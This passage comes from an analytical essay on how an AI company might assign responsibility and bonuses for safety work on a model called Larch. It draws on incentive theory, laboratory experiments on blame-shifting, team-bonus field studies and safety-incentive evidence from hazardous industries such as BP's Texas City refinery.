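Safety staff can do other work, such as writing tests, looking for new failures or building classifiers, without controlling the training run. The argument for a single owner is therefore stronger for those jobs than for fixing the model during training.

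### When one number mixes several tasks

In *Teams versus individual accountability*, Corts (2007) dropped the assumption that each task has its own performance measure. A safety score, for example, might rise because someone retrained the model on better examples or because someone built a better filter, and the company can't tell from the score alone whose work raised it.

His basic model has four tasks, two workers and two numbers. For an AI version, let x₁ be Larch's safety score for cyberattacks and x₂ its score for biological weapons, with higher scores being better. Let e₁ be effort on retraining the model against cyber misuse and e₂ effort on a cyber filter, and let e₃ and e₄ be the same for biology. Then:

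x₁ = e₁ + γe₂ + noise

x₂ = e₃ + γe₄ + noise

All four tasks are equally valuable to the company, but the scores count filter work γ times, where γ is at least 1. If the tests contain mostly crude requests that a filter easily catches, γ might be 3. A unit of filter work would then raise the score three times as much as a unit of retraining, without doing more good. An effort of e costs the worker e²/2, so the ideal effort on each task is 1.

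Under individual accountability, one worker does both cyber tasks and receives a commission on the cyber score, while the other does the same for biology. OpenAI's separate leads for cyber and biological risk would be close to this if each controlled both the training fixes and the filters. Under the arrangement Corts calls "teams", both workers' pay depends on both scores. In the version most like an AI company, one worker does all the retraining, as a capability team might, and the other builds both filters, as a safety team might. Corts's main version pairs the tasks differently, but he notes that the results are the same.

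Each worker's effort on a task equals the commission multiplied by the task's weight in the score. With γ = 3 and no noise, the best single commission for the cyber worker is 0.4. That produces too little retraining (0.4 units) and too much filter work (1.2 units), and no single commission can correct both. With teams, the company can pay the retrainer a commission of 1 and the filter builder a third of that on the same score, which brings both efforts to 1.

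Corts derives when this advantage is worth having. If workers don't mind risk, teams are better whenever γ is above 1, and the two arrangements do equally well when it is exactly 1 (Propositions 1 and 2). If workers dislike risk and γ = 1, individual accountability is better, because teams then add risk without any offsetting benefit (Proposition 3). Between these cases, teams are better if γ is large enough, and individual accountability is better if workers dislike risk strongly enough (Propositions 4 and 5).

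When both scores are equally noisy, his formula for the gain from using teams is fairly simple. Write s for the workers' risk aversion multiplied by the variance of the noise. Then:

G = 1/(1 + s) + γ²/(γ² + s) − (1 + γ)²/(1 + γ² + s)

The first two terms add up to the value that teams produce after effort and risk costs, and the last term is the value under individual accountability. Neither value can exceed 2. At s = 1 and γ = 3, teams produce 0.50 + 0.90 = 1.40, about 0.05 less than the 1.45 under individual accountability. At γ = 4, teams produce 1.44, about 0.05 more than the 1.39 under individual accountability.

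| Weight of filter work (γ) | Gain from teams, no noise (s = 0) | Accurate score (s = 0.1) | Noisy score (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.00 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.05 |

Teams become worthwhile when γ reaches about 3.5 with a noisy score, or about 1.5 with an accurate one. A company can make the score more accurate by using more test requests, because the variance of sampling noise falls in proportion to the number of requests. If s is 1 with 1,000 requests, it is 0.1 with 10,000. A larger test therefore strengthens the case for a shared safety KPI, and at γ = 3 it makes teams worthwhile when they otherwise would not be. But more requests reduce only sampling noise. If all 10,000 are crude requests of the same kind, the score is a precise measurement of the wrong mixture, and γ is as high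 as before.

The advantage of teams also depends on paying the two workers at different rates. If the company gives both the same commission α on each score, as it might by putting an identical KPI in everyone's review, Corts's equations give a retraining effort of α and a filter effort of γα. Individual accountability produces the same unequal efforts. The only difference is that noise in each score now affects two people's pay instead of one's. To get any benefit from teams in this model, the company would have to know which team's work the score exaggerates and give that team a weaker incentive, which few KPI schemes are likely to do.

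Corts disagrees with Holmstrom and Milgrom most directly about scores of unequal quality. If Larch's cyber score were accurate and its biology score almost pure noise, Holmstrom and Milgrom would give all the cyber work to one person and all the biology work to another. Corts's Proposition 6 is that teams are better if one score is accurate enough and the other noisy enough, because both workers can then put the right amount of effort into cyber. The second score has to be very noisy. With γ = 2 and s = 0.1 for cyber, teams do worse by 0.05 if s is 10 for biology and better by 0.04 if it is 100. At 100, the company pays almost no commission on the biology score under either arrangement, so sharing it adds little risk.

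That result should worry anyone concerned about biological weapons, because almost nobody is doing the biology work. Corts's workers make no effort without a commission, so the company in effect gives up on whatever it can't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's workers do some work on a flat salary, so in their model it makes sense to give the biology tasks to a salaried specialist. Their advice seems better for a danger that is severe and hard to test, provided the company can find people who will do the job without a bonus.

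Corts also assumes that all four tasks are useful, even if the score exaggerates the value of some, but Larch's cosmetic fix is worth nothing. A retrainer with a strong commission could choose it over honest retraining, and weakening the filter builder's commission wouldn't remove that temptation.

In Corts's model, each task still belongs to only one party, even though both are paid on the same scores. One only does the retraining, and the other only builds filters. An AI company that shared the KPI without settling who does the retraining would have the shared accountability in Corts's model but not the division of tasks.

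When a metric mixes tasks, a company can add another metric instead of sharing the first. Corts's Proposition 7 implies that, leaving risk aside, an employer can generally get the right effort on every task only if no worker has more tasks than there are separate metrics. With six tasks and two metrics, it would need at least three workers. The metrics also have to respond to the tasks in different ways. Measuring needless refusals as well as harmful answers gives a company another such metric, and may make sharing unnecessary.

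### Paying people to help each other

The workers in Corts's model don't help each other, but a capability researcher might well help the safety team write a better test. Hideshi Itoh's *Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations* (1991) lets each worker choose how much effort to put into their own task and how much into someone else's. In this model, the employer wants either a clear division of labour or substantial teamwork, but never just a little help between workers. On this theory, it is hard to justify tying a token share of a capability researcher's bonus, such as 2%, to safety.

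Joint responsibility can be best in Itoh's work partly because he makes a different assumption about what tires people. *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations* (1991) uses the same kind of model as Holmstrom and Milgrom but assumes that each task becomes tedious separately, so switching tasks is a relief. For example, suppose that two tasks each need one unit of effort, the cost of effort is half its square, and each commission equals the cost of the last bit of effort. The risk cost is then proportional to the sum of the squared commissions.

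| What tires the worker | Each does one whole task | Each does half of both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom | Effort cost 1, risk 2 | Effort cost 1, risk 4 |
| Each task separately, as in Itoh | Effort cost 1, risk 2 | Effort cost 0.5, risk 1 |

Sharing doubles the risk under one assumption and halves it under the other. Itoh proves that, with two large tasks and independent noise, the employer should make both workers responsible for both tasks. Each worker eases off a little when the other helps, but the last bit of effort is the most expensive to obtain, and the employer saves more on that than it loses to free-riding.

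Some safety work probably fits Itoh's assumption. Reading thousands of borderline answers is tedious, and two people who each do half may well do it better than one. But three weeks before Larch's launch, everyone is so busy that an hour on safety takes an hour away from other work. Sharing is then more likely to have the drawbacks that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. This is another reason to bring capability staff into safety work early, if at all.

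Suppose two groups each train a version of Larch, and both scores fall because the grading program becomes stricter halfway through the year. The company could cancel out this bad luck by paying each group for its results relative to the other's, but each would then gain from the other's failures and might withhold help or even sabotage the other's work. Itoh finds that cooperation is better when the noise in the two scores is only weakly correlated. If the employer can't prevent sabotage and the two tasks are about equally hard to reward, cooperation is better however strong the correlation is.

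He also considers private agreements between workers, such as a promise to cover for each other. These can help the employer if the workers see each other's effort, because they can then enforce standards that the employer can't. Safety engineers who sit with the post-training group, for example, would know whether its leader was really working on the careful fix. But Itoh contrasts this with an earlier model by the economist Jean Tirole, in which a supervisor and a worker can collude to hide information from the employer. Safety staff who run the official test are in the supervisor's position. A private agreement with the capability team might get Larch fixed sooner, but it might also lead the safety staff to leave the 4% out of their report.

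*Job Design, Delegation, and Cooperation* (Itoh, 1993) assumes that the employer can measure only the overall result of two tasks. If two workers' pay already depends on that result, letting them help with each other's task adds no further risk, so sharing can be worthwhile even when the tasks compete strongly for effort. But having one person do both may be better. With risk and effort costs set to 1, one person produces a value of 0.67 if the tasks don't interfere with each other, against 0.5 for two specialists, because only one person bears the risk from noise in the result. If the tasks compete fully, the single worker produces 0.25. So if a company can measure only an overall result, and capability and safety work don't interfere with each other, it could consider giving both to the same team instead of asking two teams to share a score.

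### The assumptions that decide it

A company choosing between these models would first want to know whether its staff would do unmeasured safety work without a bonus. Many people in safety teams presumably would, since concern about the risks is often why they took the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to offer steady pay and sole responsibility for the work that is hardest to measure suits them. A capability researcher under pressure to ship may be more like the workers in Corts's model, who do only what their pay encourages. The two groups may therefore need different contracts even if they work on the same AI model.

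It also matters who knows best what affects the score. In *Job Design and Incentives*, Balmaceda (2011) assumes that workers learn, after signing a contract, which of their tasks will affect their score the most. They then work on those tasks at the expense of others that are worth more to the employer. Employers respond by narrowing jobs, sometimes to a single task each. Workers who have their own standards of good work game the score less, so employers can give them broader jobs. Post-training researchers surely know better than their executives what will affect a benchmark, so it is risky to give one of them a job covering both capability and safety unless that person cares about safety regardless of their score. Balmaceda gives every job its own score, though, so he doesn't address shared scores directly.

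*Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024) gives a newer argument for team pay, for an employer who doesn't know everything its workers could do. If the workers discover an easier but less productive way to work, joint pay can reduce the wage bill compared with paying purely for individual results, while keeping them about as motivated. AI staff keep finding new shortcuts, so that premise fits. But the saving on wages hardly matters beside the harm a dangerous model could do. The argument also assumes identical workers, and a capability team and a safety team are far from identical.

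Corts's assumptions seem to fit the work of fixing a model during training better than Holmstrom and Milgrom's do, because safety scores mix several kinds of work and the tasks are hard to separate. This supports making capability staff answer for some of the same scores as safety staff, as long as the scores are accurate, only one party does each task, and the two teams' incentives differ in strength. The case for a separate owner on a flat salary is stronger when the work is exploring unknown dangers.

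Holmstrom and Milgrom mention workers who manipulate their performance figures, and say that the employer should then weigh the waste against the useful effort that a commission produces. But neither they nor Corts consider a safety team whose bonus depends on a test it runs itself. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument against giving one person conflicting tasks, which Balmaceda mentions in passing, is closer to that problem.

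## Does shared responsibility make people leave the work to others?

Holmstrom and Milgrom objected to joint responsibility because it makes two people's pay depend on one noisy number. The more familiar worry is free-riding, which economic theory gives good reasons to expect. Experiments in real workplaces have found less free-riding in small groups than the theory predicts, and no average benefit from a bonus that covered hundreds of people.

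### Splitting a joint result

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analyses a team whose members can see what they produce together but not how hard each of them works. Suppose ten engineers earn money together and split it equally. Each unit of effort adds $1,000 to the total, and an effort of e causes tiredness and lost time that the engineer values at 500e² dollars. The ideal effort is 1, where the last bit of work adds as much as it costs. But an engineer who keeps only a tenth of what they add will stop at 0.1. The team then earns $1,000 instead of $10,000, and its gain after effort costs falls from $5,000 to $950. In a team of n engineers, each would stop at an effort of 1/n.

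No rule that always pays out everything the team earns can solve this, even if it splits the money unequally. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of teaching notes that fills the gaps in Holmstrom's proof, explains why. Suppose everyone is working at the ideal level and one engineer slacks off slightly, so that the team's earnings fall by $10. That engineer has saved about $10 worth of effort, so their pay has to fall by at least as much to deter slacking. Since nobody can tell who slacked, the rule has to take $10 from each of the ten engineers, or $100 altogether, but it can't do that and still pay out everything the team earns, because earnings fell by only $10.

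Holmstrom's solution is to let someone outside the team keep some of the money. An employer could promise each engineer $600 if the total reaches $10,000 and nothing if it falls short. If the others work, anyone who slacks saves at most $500 and loses $600, so all ten have a reason to work. The employer keeps $4,000 when they succeed and everything when they fail. Holmstrom argued that this gives firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships, whose members divide all the income among themselves. But if each engineer expects the other nine to do nothing, nobody works, because reaching the target alone would take more effort than the $600 is worth.

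For Larch, the equivalent would be a bonus that everyone loses if the model answers more than 2% of harmful requests. The threat is strong only if one person's slacking is sure to cause a miss, and test noise removes that certainty. If Larch's true rate is exactly 2%, a test of 1,000 requests will show more than 2% about 44% of the time. If one engineer's slacking raised the true rate to 2.01%, the chance of a miss would rise by only about 0.9 percentage points, which would cost that engineer about $180 of a $20,000 bonus on average. To make the average cost of slacking $20,000, the company would have to offer everyone a bonus of more than $2 million.

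Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that Holmstrom's scheme does not generally produce the ideal effort from people who dislike risk. He also found that, among contracts that pay out everything the team earns, a "massacre" contract can work in the widest range of cases. This contract punishes all but one member of the team after a bad result, so an AI company seems unlikely to use it with its researchers.

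### Why managers hesitate to blame a team

The employer in Holmstrom's model has no qualms about punishing ten people because one of them slacked. Many managers would have qualms about this, and *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) shows how those qualms can cause free-riding even if the company measures the result perfectly and can afford any bonus.

In their model, a project needs work from at least two people. One randomly chosen member gets the first chance to take charge by doing some work and asking the others for help. If that member does nothing, another gets the chance, and so on. Members dislike refusing a colleague who has already put in effort, so anyone who takes charge can get the project done. The manager sees only whether the project succeeded. After a failure, the manager can withhold bonuses but wants to punish only someone who was responsible,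 meaning that their choice caused the failure and others could reasonably have expected them to choose differently.

Suppose the capability lead and the safety lead are jointly responsible for Larch's 4%, and neither organises the careful fix. The lead who had the first chance can say that the other might still have stepped in. Only the lead who had the last chance caused the failure, and the manager doesn't know who that was. If the bonus is b and the manager puts a cost of κ on punishing an innocent person, the manager will withhold the bonus only if the probability of guilt is above 1 − b/κ. With b at $20,000 and κ at $50,000, the threshold is 60%. Each lead is 50% likely to be guilty, so the manager pays both bonuses. The leads can work this out in advance, so neither takes charge.

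Naming one responsible person stops people from leaving the work to others, but only if the company protects everyone else from punishment. If only the capability lead can lose a bonus, nobody expects the safety lead to step in, and the capability lead can't pass the responsibility on. The manager knows whom to blame, so the threat of punishment is believable and the capability lead makes the fix. If the manager can still punish the others, the appointment changes nothing and both leads go back to waiting for each other. Credit for a success, however, is shared by everyone whose work was essential.

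The model also implies that if only one member can get the others to help, that person is responsible for a failure whatever the organisation chart says, as long as the manager can punish them. At Larch's maker this is probably the capability lead, who controls the training runs. Naming the safety lead as responsible instead could make things worse, because it would protect from blame the one person able to arrange six weeks of retraining.

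Li and Schnedler do not test their theory, but they cite a large field experiment by Cappelen and colleagues in which most people preferred to spare the guilty rather than risk punishing the innocent. They also assume that colleagues always respond to a request for help, which seems doubtful three weeks before a launch. Their argument applies mainly to consequences that a manager decides case by case, such as promotions and interesting assignments. A formula that automatically cuts everyone's bonus after a bad score doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to blame, though test noise weakens this formula as it does Holmstrom's scheme.

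### Shifting blame in the laboratory

Psychologists have studied diffusion of responsibility since the 1960s, originally to explain why people in groups are slower to act. Some newer experiments test whether people behave worse when they think their own choice won't decide the result. Li and Schnedler cite Falk and colleagues (2020), who linked people's willingness to kill a mouse to whether they believed their choice would be decisive, and Feess and colleagues (2020), who found that having a decisive vote affected whether people voted to take money from a charity.

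Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied whom people punish when one person hands a decision to another. They divided students in Zurich into groups of four. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points for each player, or an unfair split of 9 points each for A and B and 1 point each for the two receivers. In some sessions, A could also let B choose. One of the receivers could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the other players. Each point was worth 3 Swiss francs, or about $2.40.

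| How the unfair split came about | Average points A lost | Average points B lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 | 5.02 |
| A delegated and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 | 5.27 |
| A delegated to a die, in separate sessions | 2.98 | 0.68 | 3.66 |

Delegating to B reduced A's punishment by 69%. Many players seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when the receivers could punish, compared with 17% when they couldn't. Players who delegated could also expect to earn more, with an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When other students played the game ten times, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

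When A delegated to B, the blame moved to B but did not shrink. The receivers took away slightly more points in total than when A made the unfair choice directly, presumably because they could see who had made the choice. Some blame did disappear when A left the choice to a die. Delegation made little difference to the outcome. In sessions with punishment, 38% of groups ended up with the unfair split when A had to decide and 39% when A could delegate. However, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber found in a 2010 experiment that delegation led to more unfair outcomes. Bartling and Fischbacher's results therefore support the idea that executives have a motive to hand unpopular safety decisions to someone else more than the idea that shared responsibility makes blame disappear.

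In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl (2013) let the intermediary choose only between two unfair options. Receivers still punished the original decision maker less, and the intermediary more, than when the decision maker chose directly. A safety lead is in a similar position if, three weeks before launch, they can choose only between shipping Larch at 4% and shipping it with the blunt fix.

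But shifting blame doesn't always work. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had a decision maker choose how to make a split, and in some cases a spokesperson announced the choice. When blame could be shifted, receivers punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily for an unfair split if the spokesperson announced it. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to the spokesperson's style of delivery. So an executive who makes a decision and has the safety lead explain it may gain nothing.

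These were short games between strangers for small sums. Colleagues at an AI company work together for years and have reputations to protect, which could make them more willing to take responsibility or more careful to avoid it.

### Team bonuses in shops and job centres

A German bakery chain tested a team bonus in 2014, although some of its managers had expected free-riding to make it useless. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2015), in *Team Incentives and Performance*, randomly assigned 97 of the chain's 193 shops to the bonus for three months. Staff in a shop that met its monthly sales target shared €100, or €300 if they beat the target by at least 4%. The average shop had seven workers.

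Sales rose by about 3%. Each dollar of bonus brought in $3.80 in extra sales and $2.10 in extra profit, and when the company extended the bonus to every shop, the other shops caught up. The staff served more customers, probably by working faster and helping each other at busy times, but didn't sell more to each one. The bonus had a larger effect in the largest shops than in the small ones, the opposite of what we would expect if free-riding were the main force.

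For tax reasons, the company had to exclude "mini-jobbers" from the bonus. These workers, who earn up to €450 a month tax-free, made up about 30% of the staff. In shops where they did a relatively large share of the work, the bonus had no effect. Friebel and colleagues conclude that the workers depended on each other's effort and that those with a bonus could not motivate those without one. The experiment didn't assign mini-jobbers to shops at random, so other differences between the shops may have contributed. Still, the result is a point in favour of sharing, because if only the safety team has a stake in Larch's 4%, it may be equally unable to motivate the people who run post-training.

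Jobcentre Plus, the British agency that paid benefits and helped unemployed people find work, tried a bonus on a much larger scale. From April 2002 to March 2003, staff in 17 of its 90 districts could earn a bonus if their district met at least two of five targets. Each of these districts employed between 264 and 1,535 people, and meeting all five targets was worth roughly 8% of average pay. *Incentives in the Public Sector* (Burgess, Propper and colleagues, 2017) compared offices in these districts with similar offices elsewhere. On average, the bonus had no significant effect on the number of people the offices placed in jobs.

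The effect varied widely with office size. Output rose by about 21% in offices with fewer than 12 front-line staff, but the effect was negligible in those with more than 37. The number of people sharing a bonus target can't easily explain this, because even the smallest district had hundreds of people and no clerk could do much to affect whether it met the target. The offices differed in how many people worked side by side. The bakery result fits this pattern better than it first appears, because even a large bakery shop is a small workplace. One exceptionally busy shop had 22 workers.

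The British evidence is weaker than the German evidence. The government did not choose the districts at random, and Burgess and colleagues had no usable figures from the previous year. The effect in small offices was no longer statistically significant when they left out offices that had switched to a new format during the scheme. Neither the 2017 paper nor an earlier version by Burgess, Propper and colleagues (2012) found that the bonus helped large teams, though the reported response changed from negative in the earlier version to "negligible" in the later one.

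Jobcentre Plus also set targets for quality, such as good service to job seekers and employers. Burgess and colleagues found no improvement in the three quality measures they could study. The agency counted job placements every month in every office, but it measured quality only once a quarter, from samples, for a whole district. A clerk could therefore be sure that an extra placement would count, but better advice probably wouldn't appear in the sample. Quality didn't clearly fall either, which Burgess and colleagues partly credit to the quality targets.

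Larch's launch date and capability score resemble the job placements, because everyone can see them and knows who helped. Its harmful-answer rate resembles the quality of service, which the agency estimated from a sample and reported for a large group. On this evidence, a company that adds a safety KPI to reviews that already reward launches might keep safety from getting worse, but it shouldn't expect much improvement.

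### When colleagues can see each other's work

One reply to Holmstrom is that colleagues notice who is slacking. The economists Eugene Kandel and Edward Lazear argued in *Peer Pressure and Partnerships* (1992) that peer pressure can offset free-riding, and that it works better in small units, where people can monitor each other. When one of the ten engineers costs the team $100, the other nine lose $10 each, which may be enough for someone to complain. In a team of 300, each colleague loses 33 cents, and hardly anyone would complain about that.

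The small job centres fit this account, although Burgess and colleagues inferred the monitoring from office size rather than observing it. The bakeries fit it less well. In the published version of their study, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2017) concluded that peer pressure did little to overcome free-riding. They gave more weight to the way one worker's effort makes another's more useful.

Large teams can sometimes overcome free-riding. Burgess and colleagues cite Knez and Simester, who concluded that monitoring among colleagues outweighed free-riding under a bonus scheme at Continental Airlines, despite the large teams. They also cite their own earlier study of British customs staff, in which a team bonus raised productivity even in quite large teams. Safety research is harder for colleagues to judge than the work in either case, because a researcher who spends a month looking for new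 kinds of harm and finds none may look much the same as one who barely tried.

Kim and Vikander (2011), in *Team-Based Incentives in Problem-Solving Organizations*, study a closer case, in which each team member has only a small chance of solving a hard problem. They assume members can see each other's effort and will stop working if a colleague shirks. That threat reduces free-riding but doesn't end it, so a company that can sign binding contracts should reward individuals rather than the team. If the company can only promise to pay, a team bonus can be better because the promise is easier to believe.

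For example, suppose five researchers each have a 10% chance of solving a safety problem in a given quarter, and the work costs each of them the equivalent of $10,000. An individual bonus has to be at least $100,000 to make the work worthwhile, so the company could owe $500,000 if all five succeeded, and might be tempted not to pay. If the company instead rewards everyone whenever at least one of them succeeds, the chance of a bonus is 41%, and a little over $24,400 each is enough, provided the researchers care sufficiently about future bonuses. The most the company could then owe is about $122,000. This is a reasonable argument for a team bonus in a research group of five whose members know each other's work, but it hardly applies to a company-wide safety score.

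### A safety KPI for hundreds of researchers

Unlike a payment from the engineers' pot of money, one person's KPI bonus needn't shrink when a colleague gets one too. A company could pay each of 300 researchers $5,000 for every percentage point they cut from Larch's harmful-answer rate. The incentive is weak because most of them can barely change the rate. The careful fix cuts it by 2.5 points, so each researcher would receive $12,500, at a total cost of $3.75 million. If all 300 contributed equally, each person's own work would add only about $42 to their bonus.

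In practice, people don't contribute equally. The head of post-training can probably decide alone whether the careful fix happens, and that decision is worth the full $12,500 to them. The company could get most of the benefit for far less money by giving the KPI only to the dozen or so people who choose the training data, run post-training and build the filters, whichever team they belong to. But the bakery experiment suggests that a bonus may fail if the group is too small and leaves out people whose help the others need.

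If a company wants to include everyone, it could imitate the small job centres by giving each group of about ten people its own metric. That is harder for a model than for a chain of offices, because hundreds of people train Larch together and it has a single harmful-answer rate. The company could split the rate by subject, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, if different groups handle each. Otherwise each group's metric would reflect the whole company's work, and the group could reasonably ignore it.

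The company might also name one accountable owner. Li and Schnedler's condition seems to rule out combining an owner with a shared KPI, because everyone else also loses money when the score is bad. A compromise would be to keep the shared penalty small and automatic, and have the manager apply their own judgement, for example on promotions, only to the owner. Their model doesn't cover this combination, but at least the manager wouldn't have to guess which of a dozen people was at fault.

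The laboratory experiments also suggest that an owner can become a scapegoat. An executive who sets Larch's launch date and then names somebody else to answer for the 4% may escape most of the blame, as Player A did, even if the owner never had a good option. A company can guard against this by giving the owner the power to postpone the launch. If it won't do that, the executive who set the date should answer for the result instead.

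## What happened when hazardous industries tied pay to safety numbers?

Factories, refineries and aircraft makers have tied pay to numbers for decades, and some of those numbers measure safety. Their experience supports two worries about a safety KPI, that people will neglect whatever it leaves out and that they will keep bad news out of it. It also gives some support for using one, because at a BP refinery in Texas one kind of safety work declined after the company stopped paying for it. Much of the evidence concerns performance pay in general. Only team bonuses for low injury counts, BP's site bonus and Boeing's company-wide score come close to a metric that production and safety staff share.

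### Paying for quantity in Chinese factories

Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted that a commission on measured work would draw effort away from unmeasured work. Hong, Hossain and colleagues tested this prediction in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), with 126 workers who packed products or assembled small parts at five Chinese firms that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers counted each worker's output, but they checked at most 5% of the items for quality and didn't record who had made the faulty ones. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every item, so they could detect a loss of quality that the managers couldn't.

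Each session took about three days. On the first day, people worked as usual. Half of them then received a letter offering a bonus for every item above an hourly target set about 24% above average output. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. On the third day the groups swapped. In one session the average bonus was about 40% of a day's pay, so this was a strong incentive.

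The bonus raised hourly output by about 16% compared with the encouraging letter. It also raised the defect rate, by 72% according to the main estimate. That estimate uses logarithms, which are undefined at zero, and workers made no mistakes in about a quarter of the hours, so the researchers added a tiny number to every rate. They report that the size of this number made no difference, but the raw averages show a smaller increase. Workers made about 1.2% of all possible mistakes with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

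The results also depended on how the firms normally paid their workers. Workers on a fixed hourly wage produced 29% more with the bonus and had a 97% higher defect rate. Workers whose pay already rose with output produced only about 4% more, and their defect rate didn't change significantly. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) stress this difference in the published version. Workers already paid by output probably responded less because they were working close to their limit.

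Capability researchers are probably more like that second group, since their promotions already depend on capability scores and launches. Another bonus for launching Larch might therefore do little extra damage to safety, but in the theory behind the experiment, this is because workers on piece rates have already shifted effort away from quality. The more useful experiment for an AI company would be to weaken the rewards for launches and see whether neglected safety work recovers.

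The factories still gained overall, because the extra output far outweighed the extra defects. That trade is reasonable for a clock maker, but a single defect in a refinery can cause losses greater than the value of years of extra output.

### When workers think someone is checking

Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Carrots that look like sticks*, found nearly the opposite, that workers who earned a piece rate did better work than workers on a flat wage. As the title suggests, workers may take a piece rate as a sign that the employer is good at checking their work, and so be careful about all of it.

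Hong and colleagues note that some earlier experiments of this type used temporary or irregular workers, so the results are hard to apply to ordinary jobs. Still, the two findings are compatible. The Chinese workers had good reason to believe that nobody would trace a faulty clock back to them. In an earlier experiment in one of the same factories, Hossain and List chose tasks where managers could see the quality of the work, and a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality.

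A study by Chetty, Saez and Sandor shows the same pattern within a single job, refereeing for an economics journal. The journal paid referees to submit their reports on time. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous comments to authors became slightly shorter.

Hong and colleagues conclude that an employer who can't tie pay to every part of a job should at least observe the other parts, and perhaps publicise the results. An AI company could publish Larch's rate of needless refusals to all staff after each training run, next to the capability score and the names of the people responsible, without attaching a bonus to it. No one would then have a direct financial reason to distort the number, though people who care about their reputation might still try. Publishing results can't help with harms that no test covers.

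These experiments weren't about safety, and none involved a shared metric, since each worker earned a bonus for their own output. They are evidence about what a launch bonus could do to safety work, and only indirectly about what a safety KPI could do.

### Bonuses for low injury counts

Safety bonuses are also difficult because the people who earn them often supply the data. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes two designs. A rate-based programme rewards workers for having few recorded injuries, for example by paying them $100 each after a year without any. A behaviour-based programme rewards particular actions, such as reporting a near miss or suggesting a safety improvement. In 2010, about 22% of American manufacturers had rate-based programmes and 14% had behaviour-based ones; some had both.

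A bonus tied to injury rates can lower the number of reported injuries because fewer people get hurt or because fewer of them report it. Suppose 100 workers at a plant get hurt each year and 80 report their injuries. If the plant introduces a bonus and only 60 now report, its record improves by 25% even though just as many people get hurt. Researchers can't distinguish this from a real improvement using the plant's record alone. They would have to compare it with workers' medical records, which they usually can't obtain.

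GAO searched for peer-reviewed studies from 2001 to 2011 and found six that evaluated safety incentives. All had weaknesses that prevented general conclusions.

| What the studies examined | Rate-based bonus | Behaviour-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of injuries (two studies, based on workers' perceptions) | No effect | No effect |
| Use of safe practices (one study) | Not studied | Inconclusive |
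| Injury rate, with the programmes analysed separately (one study) | No effect | Lower |
| Injury rate, with the programmes analysed together (two studies) | Lower, but the cause could be either programme | Lower, but the cause could be either programme |

These studies gave little direct support to the common claim that bonuses for low injury numbers make workers hide injuries. The only one that tested rate-based bonuses for this effect found none, but it relied on nurses' accounts of how often people at their workplaces reported injuries, and the nurses may not have known or remembered. Several of the more than 50 experts and officials GAO interviewed thought the effect was real, especially when a reward is large and an injury is minor or easy to hide. Another study supports them indirectly, with evidence that compulsory drug tests after an accident discourage workers from reporting minor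 injuries they can hide.

The case for rewarding safe behaviour is slightly better than the case for rewarding low injury rates. In the one study that separated the two, injury rates fell under behaviour-based rewards but not under rate-based ones. But the study counted recorded injuries, so the fall could reflect a change in reporting.

The experts told GAO that when one injury costs a whole team its bonus, peer pressure makes under-reporting more likely. This is the most relevant finding for shared metrics. In a team of ten with $100 each at stake, someone who reports a sprained wrist loses $100 and costs their colleagues $900, whereas with individual bonuses the colleagues would lose nothing. The peer pressure that discourages free-riding can also stop people from speaking up, so a small, close team may be the best both at getting work done and at hiding injuries.

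Larch's testers could face this pressure if they shared a KPI with the capability team and found a new way around the safeguards a week before the annual reviews. The company could avoid this by leaving the testers out of the KPI, or by keeping separate counts of the problems its own staff report and the problems outsiders find first.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, has favoured rewards for participation. It runs a scheme that exempts employers with excellent safety systems from routine inspections, and in June 2011 it barred members from using bonuses based on injury rates. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) lists some alternatives from OSHA's guidance, including T-shirts for safety committee members and modest rewards for suggestions. Small prizes seem sensible because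 a large payment for each reported hazard would tempt people to report many trivial ones.

Customers also put pressure on companies to show a low injury rate. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those whose prospective customers asked to see their injury rates had rate-based bonuses, compared with 13% of those whose customers didn't ask. An AI company whose customers compare harmful-answer rates before buying might feel similar pressure to include that rate in staff reviews.

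GAO concluded that the way an employer manages safety generally has more influence on reporting than any single programme. Three of the four studies that examined this found more reporting at workplaces with a good safety culture, such as open communication and no fear of blame. The finding is partly circular, since a workplace where people report freely will tend to score well on open communication. It is still consistent with the three dismissed OpenAI researchers' fear that colleagues would stop speaking up.

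### The bonus at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit. Shortly after 1 p.m., the tower held 158 feet of liquid, but the control system showed less than 8 feet. Managers knew before the restart that some instruments were faulty. Liquid escaped and caught fire, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180.

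The CSB, the US federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, concluded in 2007 that BP had wrongly measured and rewarded personal safety, which covers things like falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, instead of process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. A site can be good at one and bad at the other.

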